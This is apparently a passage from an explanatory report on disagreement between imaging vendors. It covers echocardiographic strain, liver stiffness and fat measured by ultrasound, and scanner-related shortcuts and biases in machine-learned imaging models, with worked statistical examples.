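Conditions in the study were better than in an ordinary clinic. The researchers chose people whose hearts showed up well on ultrasound, company specialists were present, and the main comparison used the better of each person's two recordings. Differences are likely to be larger in a busy clinic with a different sonographer at each visit. Balinisteanu and colleagues measured peak strain during contraction instead of end-systolic strain, the task force's default. The two can differ in patients whose strain peaks early, and the study included many people with damaged hearts.

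The 0.6-point figure applies only to the five current packages. Siemens took part with an older machine and program because European regulators had not yet cleared its latest ones. Epsilon supplied an older version of its software, and Medis supplied a research-only version. Newer versions might agree better, but many hospitals keep older equipment for years.

In some of their analyses, the researchers compared each package with the average of the current semi-automated packages. This favours the packages included in the average. If four packages read 15%, 15%, 16% and 18%, the fourth is 2 points above the average of all four, but 2.7 points above the average of the other three. The pairwise differences in the table don't have this problem. The study couldn't test accuracy, because nobody knew the patients' true strain. To test accuracy, the task force has also used computer-generated images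 with known strain, for example in *Quality Assurance of Segmental Strain Values Provided by Commercial 2-D Speckle Tracking* (2021).

The most important gap is that no package analysed images from more than one maker, although some software accepts them. Caas Qardia, Epsilon, Medis and Us2.ai analysed only GE recordings, and the Philips program, which came from TomTec, analysed only Philips recordings. The study therefore can't show whether any package gives the same result on different scanners.

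For the same reason, it can't separate the effect of the images from that of the software. Balinisteanu and colleagues conclude that the algorithms play a "paramount role" because packages gave different results from the same GE images. For example, Medis gave values for mid-/full-wall strain 0.8 points lower than Epsilon did. These differences show that algorithms matter, but not that they matter more than the images.

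### What happens when a patient switches

Balinisteanu and colleagues calculated each package's smallest detectable change, also called the repeatability coefficient. It averaged about 2.5 percentage points for the current semi-automated packages, ranging from 2.0 for GE's mid-/full-wall strain to 2.9 for Philips. After a switch to another company's package, the average rose to 3.9 points.

By these figures, the chemotherapy patient's 3-point fall would probably be real if both readings had come from one typical package, but after a switch it could be measurement error. After a switch, strain would have to fall by nearly 20% of its starting value to be distinguishable from error, well beyond the 12% fall at which heart-protecting drugs become reasonable to consider. Even without a switch, a 12% fall from a starting strain of 20% is only 2.4 points, about the smallest change that a typical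 package can detect.

Switching layers between scans could do more harm by hiding a real fall in strain. If her first scan measured mid-wall strain and her second measured endocardial strain, a true fall from 20% to 17% might appear as a fall from 20% to about 19%. Her doctor would then see little reason to act.

The task force left the choice of layer open in 2015. Thomas and colleagues now recommend mid-/full-wall strain because the full wall contains more speckle to track, an imperfect view or an unusually shaped heart affects the result less, and most published normal values use it. They estimate that endocardial strain is about 1 point higher, a smaller gap than the 1.9 points in the head-to-head study. Published lower limits of normal differ accordingly. One large study of endocardial strain put the limit at 17% for men and 18% for women, while a pooled analysis that mostly used GE's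 mid-/full-wall method put it at 16%.

Thomas and colleagues still prefer patients to stay with one company's software but accept a switch made "with care", which they don't define. The head-to-head figures suggest that this should at least include checking that both readings used the same layer and the same timing, and not treating a fall of less than about 4 points after a switch as proof of heart damage. If the first clinic has kept its recording, analysing both recordings with one program is safer still.

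### Segments and timing

GLS averages over the whole ventricle, so many tracking errors cancel out. Measures of a single segment or of contraction timing lack this advantage. In *Variability and Reproducibility of Segmental Longitudinal Strain Measurement* (2018), Badano and other task force members compared segments in 63 people on machines from seven makers. Average segmental strain differed by up to 4.5 points between vendors. In the worst case, the bias was −4.6 points, with limits of agreement 7.5 points on either side, so one vendor's reading could be 12 points below another's. Peak systolic strain differed by an average of 2.5 to 4.9 points between repeat scans with the same vendor. In the 2025 study, the corresponding difference for GLS was at most 1.6 points.

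Segmental strain can still reveal damage. Mirea, Pagourelias and colleagues (2018), in *Intervendor Differences in the Accuracy of Detecting Regional Functional Abnormalities*, used magnetic resonance imaging to identify segments scarred through the full thickness of the heart wall. Every vendor's software measured lower average strain in these segments than in scar-free ones. The area under the curve, here the probability that a randomly chosen scarred segment has lower strain than a randomly chosen scar-free one, ranged from 0.74 to 0.83 (0.5 would be guessing). But average strain in scar-free segments ranged from 15.1% to 20.7% across vendors, so a cut-off that works well with one vendor's software may label many scar-free segments as scarred with another's.

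Thomas and colleagues conclude that segmental values vary too much for clinical use, but they still advise doctors to look for a regional pattern that suggests amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. In this pattern, average strain at the apex is more than twice that in the rest of the ventricle. Using a ratio avoids some vendor differences, because a program that reads 10% too low everywhere leaves it unchanged. Smoothing, however, can change the ratio. If the apex shortens by 20% and the rest by 9%, the ratio is 2.2. A program that smooths these values to 18% and 10% gives a ratio of 1.8, and the patient no longer meets the criterion. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which two vendors differed significantly on this measure, and they suspect smoothing was the cause.

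Timing measures agree even less well. Doctors have hoped to use them to predict who will benefit from cardiac resynchronisation therapy, a pacemaker treatment for hearts whose walls contract out of step. In *Comparison of strain parameters in dyssynchronous heart failure between speckle tracking echocardiography*, van Everdingen, Maass and colleagues (2017) used both the scanner maker's software and TomTec's to analyse recordings of 211 candidates for this treatment. For peak strain, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for almost none, was 0.72 between GE and TomTec and 0.75 between Philips and TomTec. For the delay between the peaks of the two opposite walls, it was only 0.08 and 0.03.

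The average delays from GE and TomTec differed by only 2 milliseconds, but the standard deviation of the differences was 226 milliseconds. That puts the limits of agreement about 440 milliseconds either side of the mean difference, which is longer than a typical contraction. One likely reason is that weak muscle often has no clear peak. If a wall stays close to 8% strain for 200 milliseconds, an error of 0.1 points can move the apparent peak by 200 milliseconds while barely changing the peak strain. The researchers also used TomTec's endocardial results but measured the whole wall with the other two programs, which probably added to the disagreement.

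Good agreement on GLS in adults doesn't guarantee the same in children, whose hearts are smaller and beat faster. According to *Applications of speckle tracking echocardiography in paediatric and congenital heart disease*, an expert consensus paper, intraclass correlations for children's GLS are 0.88 to 0.90 between GE and TomTec but can be as low as 0.34 between GE and Philips. Older software may explain part of the disagreement. Version 10.5 of Philips's QLAB tends to give higher strain values than version 10.8, especially in older children, so a child's heart can appear to weaken after a software update even if it hasn't changed.

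## Comparing liver stiffness and liver fat across scanners

Researchers can check liver measurements by scanning a phantom, a block of material whose properties stay the same from scan to scan, on every company's machine. This is harder to do for heart strain. Scanner manufacturers have used phantoms to bring their stiffness readings closer together, but a liver behaves differently from a simple phantom, and patients' readings still vary considerably between scanners.

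### How a scanner measures stiffness

Chronic liver disease can gradually fill the liver with scar tissue (fibrosis), which makes it stiffer. A biopsy shows the scarring directly, but a scan is safer and easier to repeat. Many scanners measure stiffness with a push pulse, a focused, high-energy burst of ultrasound that briefly shifts the tissue. This creates a shear wave, a ripple that travels sideways from the pulse and moves faster through stiffer tissue. The scanner then tracks this wave with ordinary imaging pulses (Ferraioli, Barr and colleagues, 2024, *WFUMB Guideline/Guidance on Liver Multiparametric Ultrasound*).

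The software calculates the wave's speed from its arrival times. If the wave passes a point 4 mm from the push after 2.5 milliseconds and a point 8 mm away after 5 milliseconds, its speed is 4 mm per 2.5 milliseconds, or 1.6 metres per second (m/s). A timing error of 0.12 milliseconds would change the calculated speed by about 5%. The scanner needs a very high frame rate, because at 50 frames per second the wave would travel 32 mm between frames.

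Many scanners convert shear wave speed (SWS) to stiffness in kilopascals (kPa):

E = 3ρc²

Scanners calculate liver stiffness as E = 3ρc², where E is the stiffness, c is the shear-wave speed and ρ is the tissue density, which they assume is 1,000 kg/m³, the same as water. A speed of 1.60 m/s gives a stiffness of 7.7 kPa. If the scanner measures 1.68 m/s instead, the speed is 5% too high and the stiffness, at 8.5 kPa, is 10% too high. Because squaring the speed roughly doubles any small percentage error, a percentage difference between scanners means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to speed or stiffness. Ferraioli and colleagues allow for this in their quality rule, which accepts a spread between successive readings of up to 30% in kilopascals but only 15% in metres per second.

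### Why machines disagree about the same liver

The formula assumes that the tissue is perfectly elastic, in which case shear waves of every frequency travel through it at the same speed. Liver is also somewhat viscous, which makes high-frequency waves travel faster than low-frequency ones. The mix of frequencies a push pulse creates depends on the pulse's width and duration, and manufacturers use different pulses.

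Suppose waves travel through a patient's liver at 1.5 m/s at 100 hertz (vibrations per second) and 1.7 m/s at 200 hertz. If machine A produces mainly 100-hertz waves and machine B mainly 200-hertz waves, A gives a stiffness of 6.8 kPa and B gives 8.7 kPa. The results differ by 28% even though both machines measured their waves correctly.

Phantoms show this effect too. *Radiological Society of North America/Quantitative Imaging Biomarker Alliance Shear Wave Speed Bias* (Palmeri, Milkowski and colleagues, 2021) compared elastic phantoms with viscoelastic ones, in which shear wave speed depends on frequency, as it does in liver. The 95% interval for differences between systems was ±9.6% in the elastic phantoms and ±15.3% in the viscoelastic ones, or roughly ±20% and ±30% when speed is converted to stiffness in kilopascals. Frequency dependence may not explain the whole increase, because the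 researchers used 5 types of machine for the elastic phantoms and 12 for the viscoelastic ones.

Magnetic resonance elastography, which shakes the tissue at a chosen frequency and tracks the waves with MRI, gave more direct evidence. In the viscoelastic phantoms, its wave speeds matched those from the ultrasound machines best at 140 hertz and were 12% lower than them at 60 hertz, the frequency hospitals use. Even after removing all random error, a scanner maker would therefore still have to choose which frequency to measure.

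Stiffness readings also depend on depth. Aldehani, Savaridas and Manfredi (2026), in *Quantitative Shear Wave Elastography*, used a robot arm to scan a breast phantom containing eight balls of known stiffness. They tested two machines, a Samsung HS50 and a SuperSonic Imagine Aixplorer, and each reproduced its own readings to within about 0.5% on average. When a ball was 25 mm deep, the Samsung's reading was 0.6% too low and the Aixplorer's was 6.4% too low. For a ball of the same size and stiffness at 95 mm, the errors were 25% and 34%.

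Readings from the two machines had a correlation of 0.995, but correlation shows only that the readings rise and fall together. The limits of agreement were −12.3 to 26.4 kPa. Much of this disagreement comes from one ball that was very deep and far stiffer than a typical liver. The machines differed by 31 kPa on that ball, and without it the average difference would fall from 7.1 to about 3.6 kPa. The study is more useful as a warning about depth and about relying on correlation than as an estimate of how much the machines would differ in livers.

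For the liver, Ferraioli and colleagues recommend measuring stiffness 4 to 4.5 cm from the probe, where the ultrasound push is strongest on most machines. By 6 to 7 cm, the push is often too weak to produce a good shear wave. Breathing also affects the reading. In one group of adults, measured stiffness was 20% to 25% lower during free breathing than during a breath hold, so two clinics that give different breathing instructions could get different results even with identical scanners.

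### The same patients on two scanners

The largest comparison in patients comes from West China Hospital, where 4,152 people had their livers measured on a Mindray Resona 7 and an Aixplorer on the same day. One of two experienced physicians examined each patient on both machines. *Shear wave elastography using sound touch elastography and supersonic shear imaging* reports an average difference of only 0.24 kPa, with limits of agreement from −6.96 to 7.44 kPa. The table shows the Resona 7 reading minus the Aixplorer reading, with patients grouped by the average of the two, using cut-offs that overlap.

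| Average reading | Patients | Average difference (kPa) | Limits of agreement (kPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kPa or less | 185 | 0.62 | −0.85 to 2.08 |
| Below 9 kPa | 2,473 | 0.78 | −2.00 to 3.57 |
| 9 to 13 kPa | 897 | 0.56 | −5.23 to 6.34 |
| Above 13 kPa | 782 | −1.83 | −15.70 to 12.03 |

Mindray gave higher readings in soft livers and lower readings in very stiff livers, so the biases partly cancelled in the overall average. The limits also widened sharply as stiffness rose, and even in the softest livers they were wide relative to the readings (−18% to 44%).

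The intraclass correlation was 0.79, which is excellent on the study's own scale. That figure overstates how closely the machines agree, because the patients' livers ranged from healthy to severely scarred. When patients differ this much, two machines whose readings differ by several kilopascals will still rank most of them in a similar order.

Successive readings within one examination varied little on either machine, which suggests that random error isn't the main cause of the disagreement. But the physicians didn't remove the probe and repeat the whole examination, so the study can't show how much of the spread is a true patient-by-device interaction.

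Smaller studies have found better agreement. Gilligan, Trout and colleagues compared six systems, including these two, in *Repeatability and Agreement of Shear Wave Speed Measurements* and found good agreement in a sample of 24. But a sample that small may include few very stiff livers, where machines disagree most. Using machines from one company doesn't guarantee agreement either. The West China paper cites a comparison in which two GE models differed substantially.

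### How large a change has to be

The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA) set repeatability and reproducibility coefficients for shear wave speed, which Sullivan and colleagues report in their review. A change counts as real if it reaches the relevant limit, provided that the staff and equipment meet QIBA's requirements. These are the limits for measurements 4.5 cm deep:

| Between the two scans | 0.9–1.2 m/s | 1.2–2.2 m/s | 2.2–5.0 m/s |
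|---|---|---|---|
| Same scanner and operator | 14% | 11% | 28% |
| Different scanner or operator, same site | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| Different scanner or operator, different sites | 22% | 17% | 33% |

The second and third rows also apply if both the scanner and the operator change, so they don't isolate the effect of the scanner. At a depth of 7 cm, the limits for the middle range of speeds rise to 14%, 17% and 19%.

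Suppose a patient's shear wave speed rises from 1.60 to 1.83 m/s. QIBA divides the change by the average of the two readings, which gives 0.23 / 1.715 = 13.4%. This counts as a real change if the same operator used the same scanner for both readings, because it exceeds the 11% limit for that case. With a different operator or scanner, the limit is 14% at one site and 17% across sites, so a 13.4% change is too small to count.

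Small arithmetic mistakes can reverse that conclusion. Dividing by the first reading instead of the average gives 14.4%, which appears to exceed the 14% limit. Converting the same readings to kilopascals gives 7.7 and 10.0 kPa, a change of about 27%, which would wrongly appear to exceed all three limits.

QIBA derived the limits from phantoms, and Sullivan and colleagues warn that these limits may not reflect performance in patients. QIBA also had no fully defined standard for the true shear-wave speed, so it made no claim about bias.

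Readings vary much more in patients. Pierce, Ozturk and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility and Repeatability of US Shear-Wave and Transient Elastography*, examined 40 adults with fatty liver disease on five shear wave systems and a sixth device that works differently. Each person had 12 examinations over two days within a week, with a different operator each day. For the five shear wave systems, the repeatability coefficient was 21.0% of the shear wave speed when the system, operator and day stayed the same, ranging from 13.9% to 35.0% across individual systems. The reproducibility coefficient was 30.7% when the operator and day changed but the system did not, and 52.7% when only the system changed.

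Switching systems therefore mattered more than changing both the operator and the day. A patient's readings could be 1.6 m/s (7.7 kPa) on one system and 2.5 m/s (18.8 kPa) on another on the same day and still be within the 52.7% limit. The 13.4% rise in the other patient's speed would be within the limit of even the most repeatable system, so it might not be real even if nothing about the examination had changed.

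The two sets of limits aren't directly comparable, because Pierce and colleagues pooled patients with different speeds and QIBA's limits are much wider for stiff livers. A sample of 40 also leaves some uncertainty. Still, the gap between 17% and 52.7% is too large for doctors to rely on the phantom limits after a patient switches scanners.

### The rule of four

Different scanners have had different liver stiffness cut-offs for the same disease, which confuses doctors who receive results from several clinics. For patients with viral hepatitis or fatty liver disease, the Society of Radiologists in Ultrasound therefore recommends one vendor-neutral set of cut-offs for all scanners that use push pulses. This set is called the "rule of four" because the cut-offs are 4 kPa apart.

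| Stiffness | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 kPa or less | Probably normal |
| Below 9 kPa | No advanced disease, unless other signs suggest it |
| 9 to 13 kPa | Possible advanced disease; needs another test |
| Above 13 kPa | Advanced disease very likely |
| Above 17 kPa | Possible high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver |

The argument for using the same cut-offs for every vendor is that neighbouring stages of fibrosis overlap in stiffness by at least as much as the vendors differ. If many patients with moderate scarring have the same stiffness as patients with mild scarring, a separate cut-off for each scanner can't reliably tell the two groups apart. The rule therefore doesn't identify the exact stage, and patients in the middle range need a second test. It also misses changes within a category, such as a rise from 9.5 to 12.5 kPa.

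But scanners that share cut-offs can still give different readings for the same person. In the West China study, 87% of the people with a Mindray reading below 7 kPa, a level that makes significant scarring unlikely, also had an Aixplorer reading below 7 kPa. Yet more than a third of the people below 7 kPa on the Aixplorer had a Mindray reading of 7 kPa or above. Of those at 5 kPa or less on the Aixplorer, only 19% were also at 5 kPa or less on the Mindray. The study had no biopsies to show which machine was right.

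The review *Imaging-based fibrosis assessment and risk stratification in MASLD* is stricter and advises against transferring cut-offs directly between makers or even software versions. If a patient changes systems, it recommends treating the result as a shift between broad risk categories and using another test to confirm any result that would change treatment. This seems safer for follow-up, because a rise from 7.7 to 10.0 kPa crosses the 9 kPa cut-off but can easily be measurement error after a change of scanner. The rule of four is easier to defend for a first examination, which only has to identify who needs further tests.

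The rule doesn't cover FibroScan, which creates the shear wave by tapping the skin instead of using a push pulse. Its cut-offs follow a "rule of five" (5, 10, 15 and 20 kPa, with a further one at 25). *Comparing attenuation parameter and liver stiffness measurement using Hepatus and Fibroscan* found limits of agreement of −5.0 to 7.2 kPa between FibroScan and Mindray's Hepatus. The devices agreed fairly well on who had advanced disease, with kappa values of 0.64 for diagnosing it and 0.69 for ruling it out. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.) Broad categories can therefore remain useful even when the measurements differ by several kilopascals.

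### How ultrasound estimates liver fat

Fat makes ultrasound fade faster as it passes through the liver. The attenuation coefficient (AC) expresses this loss in decibels per centimetre per megahertz (dB/cm/MHz). At 3 MHz, an echo from 3 cm deeper loses an extra 10.8 dB on the round trip if the AC is 0.6 and 14.4 dB if it is 0.8.

The difficulty is that the scanner also changes the strength of echoes at different depths. It focuses the beam at one depth and amplifies deeper echoes more than shallow ones. To separate these effects from the liver's, researchers can scan a reference phantom with a known AC, using the same probe and settings. If the scanner boosts echoes from 6 cm by 8 dB, it does so for both the phantom and the liver, and comparing the two removes the boost:

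AC of liver = AC of phantom + D / (2 × f × x)

D is the number of decibels by which the liver's echoes fade more than the phantom's over a depth of x centimetres, and f is the frequency in megahertz. The 2 is needed because the sound travels down and back. *Two-dimensional shear wave elastography and ultrasound-guided attenuation parameter for progressive non-alcoholic steatohepatitis* describes this method in GE's product, with a phantom whose AC is 0.44 and a frequency of 4 MHz. If the liver's echoes fade by 7.2 dB more than the phantom's over 3 cm, the liver's AC is 0.44 + 7.2 / 24 = 0.74 dB/cm/MHz.

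In that study, researchers calibrated the scanner once, before measuring any patients, and then kept the settings fixed. If a software update later boosted echoes at the bottom of the 3 cm region by 1 dB relative to the top, every AC would be about 0.04 dB/cm/MHz too low until someone recalibrated the scanner. The phantom also lacks the layers of skin, fat and muscle that distort the beam in a patient. Scanners from two makers can therefore still differ by about 0.2 dB/cm/MHz in the same patient, even after phantom calibration.

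Some scanners convert their measurements to an ultrasound fat fraction, an estimate of the percentage of fat in the liver. The usual standard is MRI, which measures the share of the combined signal from fat and water that comes from fat. Samsung's version uses a fixed formula, which Jeon and Lee (2024), in *Inter-platform reproducibility of ultrasound-based fat fraction for evaluating hepatic steatosis*, give as:

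fat fraction = −44.3 + 41.9 × TAI + 0.23 × TSI

TAI is Samsung's measure of the attenuation coefficient (AC), and TSI describes how the tissue scatters sound. A liver with a TAI of 0.80 and a TSI of 95 has an estimated fat fraction of 11.1%. If the TAI were 0.90, the estimate would be 15.3%. A percentage is easier to understand, but the formula carries any error in the AC into the estimate.

### Comparing fat measurements between makers

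*Assessment of the inter-platform reproducibility of ultrasound attenuation examination* compared three makers' methods of measuring the attenuation coefficient in 46 patients on the same day. The average coefficient was 0.75 dB/cm/MHz for Canon, 0.80 for Samsung and 0.74 for GE. The limits of agreement were −0.22 to 0.11 for Canon minus Samsung, −0.17 to 0.18 for Canon minus GE, and −0.08 to 0.20 for Samsung minus GE.

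These differences are large compared with the gaps between clinical grades, which run from 0 (no excess fat) to 3 (severe). *Ultrasound Attenuation Coefficient as a Biomarker of Hepatic Steatosis* cites cut-offs of 0.46, 0.50 and 0.52 for grades 1, 2 and 3 with one method, Att.PLUS, so a difference of 0.07 can move a reading from grade 0 to grade 3.

Other methods spread the grades further apart. In *iATT liver fat quantification for steatosis grading*, which tested Fujifilm's method, four example patients with grades 0 to 3 had ACs of 0.49, 0.69, 0.80 and 0.91. Even on that scale, a difference of 0.2 could move a patient by one or two grades. The scales also don't match. The patient with an AC of 0.49 on Fujifilm's scanner had no excess liver fat, but the same value would mean grade 1 with Att.PLUS.

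Fat fractions from different vendors may not be interchangeable, even though they share a unit. Jeon and Lee compared the Siemens and Samsung products in 41 patients. The Siemens values were 1.3 percentage points higher on average, with limits of agreement from −8.0 to 10.6 points. On MRI, steatosis grades 1, 2 and 3 start at about 5.2%, 11.3% and 17.1%, so the grades are about 6 points apart. Switching products could therefore move a patient by a whole grade or more with no change in the liver.

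Part of this disagreement is ordinary variation between repeated measurements. When the researchers repeated the Siemens measurement in a second session, the limits were −5.2 to 5.2 points. If Samsung's product is equally repeatable, which the study didn't test, ordinary variation accounts for about a third of the variance in the differences between the two products. The rest would come from the scanners, their software or the way operators used them.

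The study compared neither product with MRI, so it couldn't show which was more accurate. *Comparison of ultrasound-derived fat fraction and hepatorenal index* compared an ultrasound fat fraction with MRI. Ultrasound values were 2.4 percentage points higher on average, with limits of agreement from −7.3 to 12.1 points. By those figures, a person with 8% liver fat on MRI could get an ultrasound result from about 1% to 20%.

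### Where the operator measures

The measured AC falls as the operator places the region deeper in the liver, so the same study recommends placing it at a standard distance below the liver's surface, but not all products do this. According to *WFUMB-Recommended Versus Manufacturer-Optimized Protocols for Ultrasound-Guided Attenuation Parameter in Hepatic Steatosis Assessment*, GE's method uses a region 4 cm long that starts 4 cm below the skin. The distance from skin to liver ranged from 11 to 30 mm among Jeon and Lee's patients, so GE's region would start anywhere from 10 to 29 mm inside the liver, depending on the patient.

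The length of the region matters because the software estimates how quickly echoes fade along it. In the reference-phantom formula, a 1 dB error changes the AC by about 0.04 for a 3 cm region and about 0.08 for a 1.5 cm region. A longer region averages out more noise, but it is harder to fit between blood vessels and may extend to depths where the signal is weak.

Differences in where the measurement region is placed can also look like differences between scanners. Jeon and Lee followed each maker's instructions, placing the region at least 1.5 cm below the liver's surface on the Siemens system and at least 2 cm below it on the Samsung. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the systems and their software, because it didn't correlate with body mass index or the distance from skin to liver. But with only 41 patients, they could have missed a modest correlation, and the difference in placement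 may have contributed. Repeating the Siemens measurement at Samsung's depth would have helped separate the two explanations.

Suppose a patient's fat fraction falls from 18% to 12% after she loses weight. If both readings came from the Siemens product, the 6-point fall would be slightly larger than the variation Jeon and Lee found between sessions. If the second reading came from Samsung's product, the fall would be well within the limits of agreement, and her doctor couldn't tell from these numbers whether her liver had improved.

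## How a machine-learned measure comes to depend on the scanner

A machine-learned model works from the same images as older measures, so differences in probes, processing and export can affect it too. Training can also make it depend on the scanner in new ways, because the model learns any pattern that helps it reproduce the answers in its training examples, whether that pattern comes from the patient or the scanner. This can happen in at least five ways, and a check that detects one can miss the others.

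### Images that look unfamiliar

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and scanners are one cause. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, describe how a network trained on one scanner's images can perform worse on another's because the images look different. Training collections often contain far more images from one maker than from the rest. One collection used for *EchoDino* (2026), a model for analysing heart scans, has 16,386 studies labelled GE and 1,622 labelled Philips.

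Clinics rarely change only the scanner, so it is hard to measure the effect of image appearance alone. In *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision*, Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) moved a model for children's wrist scans from a Philips probe to a TeleMED one. An experienced sonographer took the Philips scans in 2021, while three medical students took the TeleMED scans in 2023, following a shorter protocol. Any of these changes could have made the model less accurate.

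Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026), in *Does Vendor Image Processing Matter?*, avoided this problem by changing only the image processing. They trained a small network to imitate the display processing of a GE heart scanner and used it to produce two versions of each recording, one with GE's processing and one without. They then trained programs on one version to outline the heart, and tested them on both.

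The outlines were scored by Dice overlap, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 20 cm² each that share 18 cm² have a Dice score of 0.90. When the training and test images had the same processing, the average scores differed by at most 0.003 between kinds of processing. When only the test images had GE's processing, the score fell from 0.935 to 0.892 for the cavity of the left ventricle and from 0.760 to 0.645 for the heart muscle. When only the training images had it, the scores fell by just 0.01 to 0.02.

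So the mismatch caused the harm, and neither kind of image was much harder to outline than the other. The size of the effect is less certain, because the same mismatch lowered the score by less than 0.01 in a second collection of heart scans, CAMUS, and the researchers imitated only one GE scanner with one probe. Anyone can run a rougher version of this check by exporting one recording with several display settings and seeing whether the biomarker changes.

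### The scanner as a clue to disease

Hospitals don't assign patients to scanners at random. The heart failure clinic may have one machine and the check-up clinic another, so a model can do well at detecting heart failure by recognising the machine. This is shortcut learning, which the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines as relying on an accessible clue that doesn't represent the intended clinical relationship, so that the model fails when the clue disappears or reverses.

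Suppose a hospital tests a model on these 200 patients:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 90 | 10 |
| Scanner B | 10 | 90 |

The model uses no information about the heart. It gives every image from scanner A a score of 0.9 and every image from scanner B a score of 0.1. To calculate the area under the curve (AUC), we compare each of the 100 patients with the disease with each of the 100 without it, which makes 10,000 pairs. Scanner A imaged 90 of the patients with the disease and 10 of those without it, and scanner B imaged the rest. The patient with the disease therefore has the higher score in 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs and the lower score in 10 × 10 = 100. The other 1,800 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90, which makes the model look like a good test.

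Within each scanner, however, every patient has the same score, so all 900 pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing. If the two clinics swapped machines, the overall AUC would fall to 0.10.

In real data, the machine's maker can also be correlated with disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a hospital whose wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different makers. Pneumonia was more common in one of the two patient groups, and a network could tell the groups' images apart with 100% accuracy. The researchers noticed the difference in equipment only when they looked through the images by hand.

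A model that can recognise the group doesn't necessarily use it to predict disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested this more directly. Their network detected fractures on hip X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. They then chose test patients without fractures who resembled the fracture patients in age, sex, symptoms and other personal characteristics, and the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also balanced hospital variables, including the scanner, it fell to 0.52. The scanner's own contribution is unclear because they balanced it together with variables such as the department and the urgency of the request. Another group's fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 after similar matching, although on fewer variables, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

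Balancing a test set takes many patients. A simpler check is to compare patients only with others from the same scanner. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) did this in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, using 460 liver MRI examinations from one Philips scanner and two Siemens models. Cirrhosis, the most severe stage of scarring, was present in 38% of the Philips examinations and in 61% and 52% of those from the two Siemens models. Someone who knew only which scanner took each image could therefore reach an AUC of about 0.61 across all the patients. Knowing the scanner doesn't help with the study's main measure, which was the share of same-scanner pairs in which the patient with more scarring had the higher score.

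They also left each scanner out of training in turn and tested the models on it. With all three scanners in training, a deep network scored 0.750 on the same-scanner measure and a simpler model based on texture and shape scored 0.723, a difference that could easily be chance. On scanners left out of training, the scores fell to 0.646 and 0.561, and the deep network was clearly better. A developer who tested only with all three scanners in training would have had little reason to prefer the deep network. Leaving out a scanner also leaves fewer training examples, so the switch to an unseen scanner may not explain the whole fall.

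### Labels from one company's software

Developers need a correct answer, or label, for each training image. For strain, they often use readings from existing speckle-tracking software. Judge, Duchateau and colleagues warn in *Deep Learning Strain Estimation* (2026) that networks trained this way can inherit the software's biases.

Suppose maker A's software measures GLS 2 percentage points too high. A model trained on those measurements gets the best training score by reproducing this error, and more labels from the same software won't correct it. The model might make the same error on every scanner, in which case its results would agree across scanners but differ by 2 points from those of a program without the bias.

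Mixing labels from several makers can be worse. Suppose maker A's software reads 2 points too high, maker B's reads correctly, and each hospital labels its scans with the software that came with its scanner. A model that can recognise A's images will fit these labels best by adding 2 points to its readings of A's images and nothing to its readings of B's. The hospitals would then share one program, but it would reproduce the old difference between their vendors.

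How large an inherited bias can be depends on the measure. For GLS it may now be small, given the 0.6-point figure that Balinisteanu and colleagues found for current packages. For left atrial strain measured by MRI, *Confounders, diagnostic accuracy, and reproducibility* reports average differences of 3.6 to 21.5 points between three packages, so the software used to produce the labels could matter far more than the scanner.

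Comparing a model with the software that supplied its training labels can't reveal an inherited bias, because both would be wrong in the same direction. Even if the labels came from elsewhere, comparing the model with one maker's software reveals little about its true accuracy. In *External validation of a deep learning algorithm for automated echocardiographic strain measurements*, Myhre, Hung and colleagues call their program vendor-independent, but the reference values for GLS in both groups of patients came from GE's EchoPAC. The program's average was about 0.7 points higher than EchoPAC's in one group and about 0.7 points lower in the other. This is fairly good average agreement, but it doesn't establish whether EchoPAC was right or whether the program would agree with another maker's software.

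A better check uses a reference from another source, such as simulated recordings with known strain or several companies' readings of the same scans. Judge and colleagues avoided speckle-tracking labels in training as well, by using 1,478 simulated videos whose exact motion they knew.

Some AI programs depend on a vendor's software even more directly. In *A deep learning based method for left ventricular strain measurements*, a network draws the region of interest and a commercial package then calculates the strain. That package's bias would remain in the result even if the outline were perfect.

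### Cropping and field of view

Ultrasound images of the heart are fan-shaped, and collections differ in how much black border, text and surrounding tissue they leave around the fan. A network trained only on images with the left ventricle in one part of the picture may rely on that position to locate it in every image.

Elyasi and colleagues trained five networks to outline the left ventricle, each on a different one of their six collections of heart scans, then tested every network on all six. On new images from their own collections, the networks had Dice scores of about 0.89 to 0.93 after the researchers had standardised the images. On other collections, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93.

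To standardise an image, the researchers blacked out everything outside the fan, cropped the image to the fan's edges and resized it without stretching. This helped most when they trained on HMC-QU, a collection of 488 images, and tested on EchoNet-Dynamic, which has 20,060. The Dice score rose from 0.296 to 0.777. Resizing without the crop left it at 0.296, so the framing of the heart seems to have caused much of the failure. But standardising made some other results slightly worse. For a network trained on CAMUS and tested on EchoNet-Dynamic, the score fell from 0.545 to 0.514.

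Cropping can also create a shortcut that fails on another scanner. In Pritha and colleagues' liver study, a programming error placed the crop outside the liver in 115 of the 460 examinations, so the texture-and-shape model received zeros for most of its measurements in those examinations. On two of the scanners, 74 of the 93 affected examinations came from patients with cirrhosis, compared with none of the 22 on the third. A model trained on the first two scanners could therefore learn to associate an empty crop with cirrhosis, which would mislead it on the third.

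When the training data included all three scanners, the model's AUC for cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.726, which seemed acceptable. When the model was trained without that scanner, its AUC there was 0.171, far worse than guessing, which led the researchers to find an error. After they fixed it, the AUC was 0.568 with the third scanner in the training data and 0.519 without it. The error had gone unnoticed in the ordinary test, with all three scanners in training, because it raised the AUC.

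A tester can check for this kind of dependence by cropping the same recording a little wider, narrower or off-centre and seeing whether the biomarker changes. Inspecting the cropped images separately for each scanner also helps.

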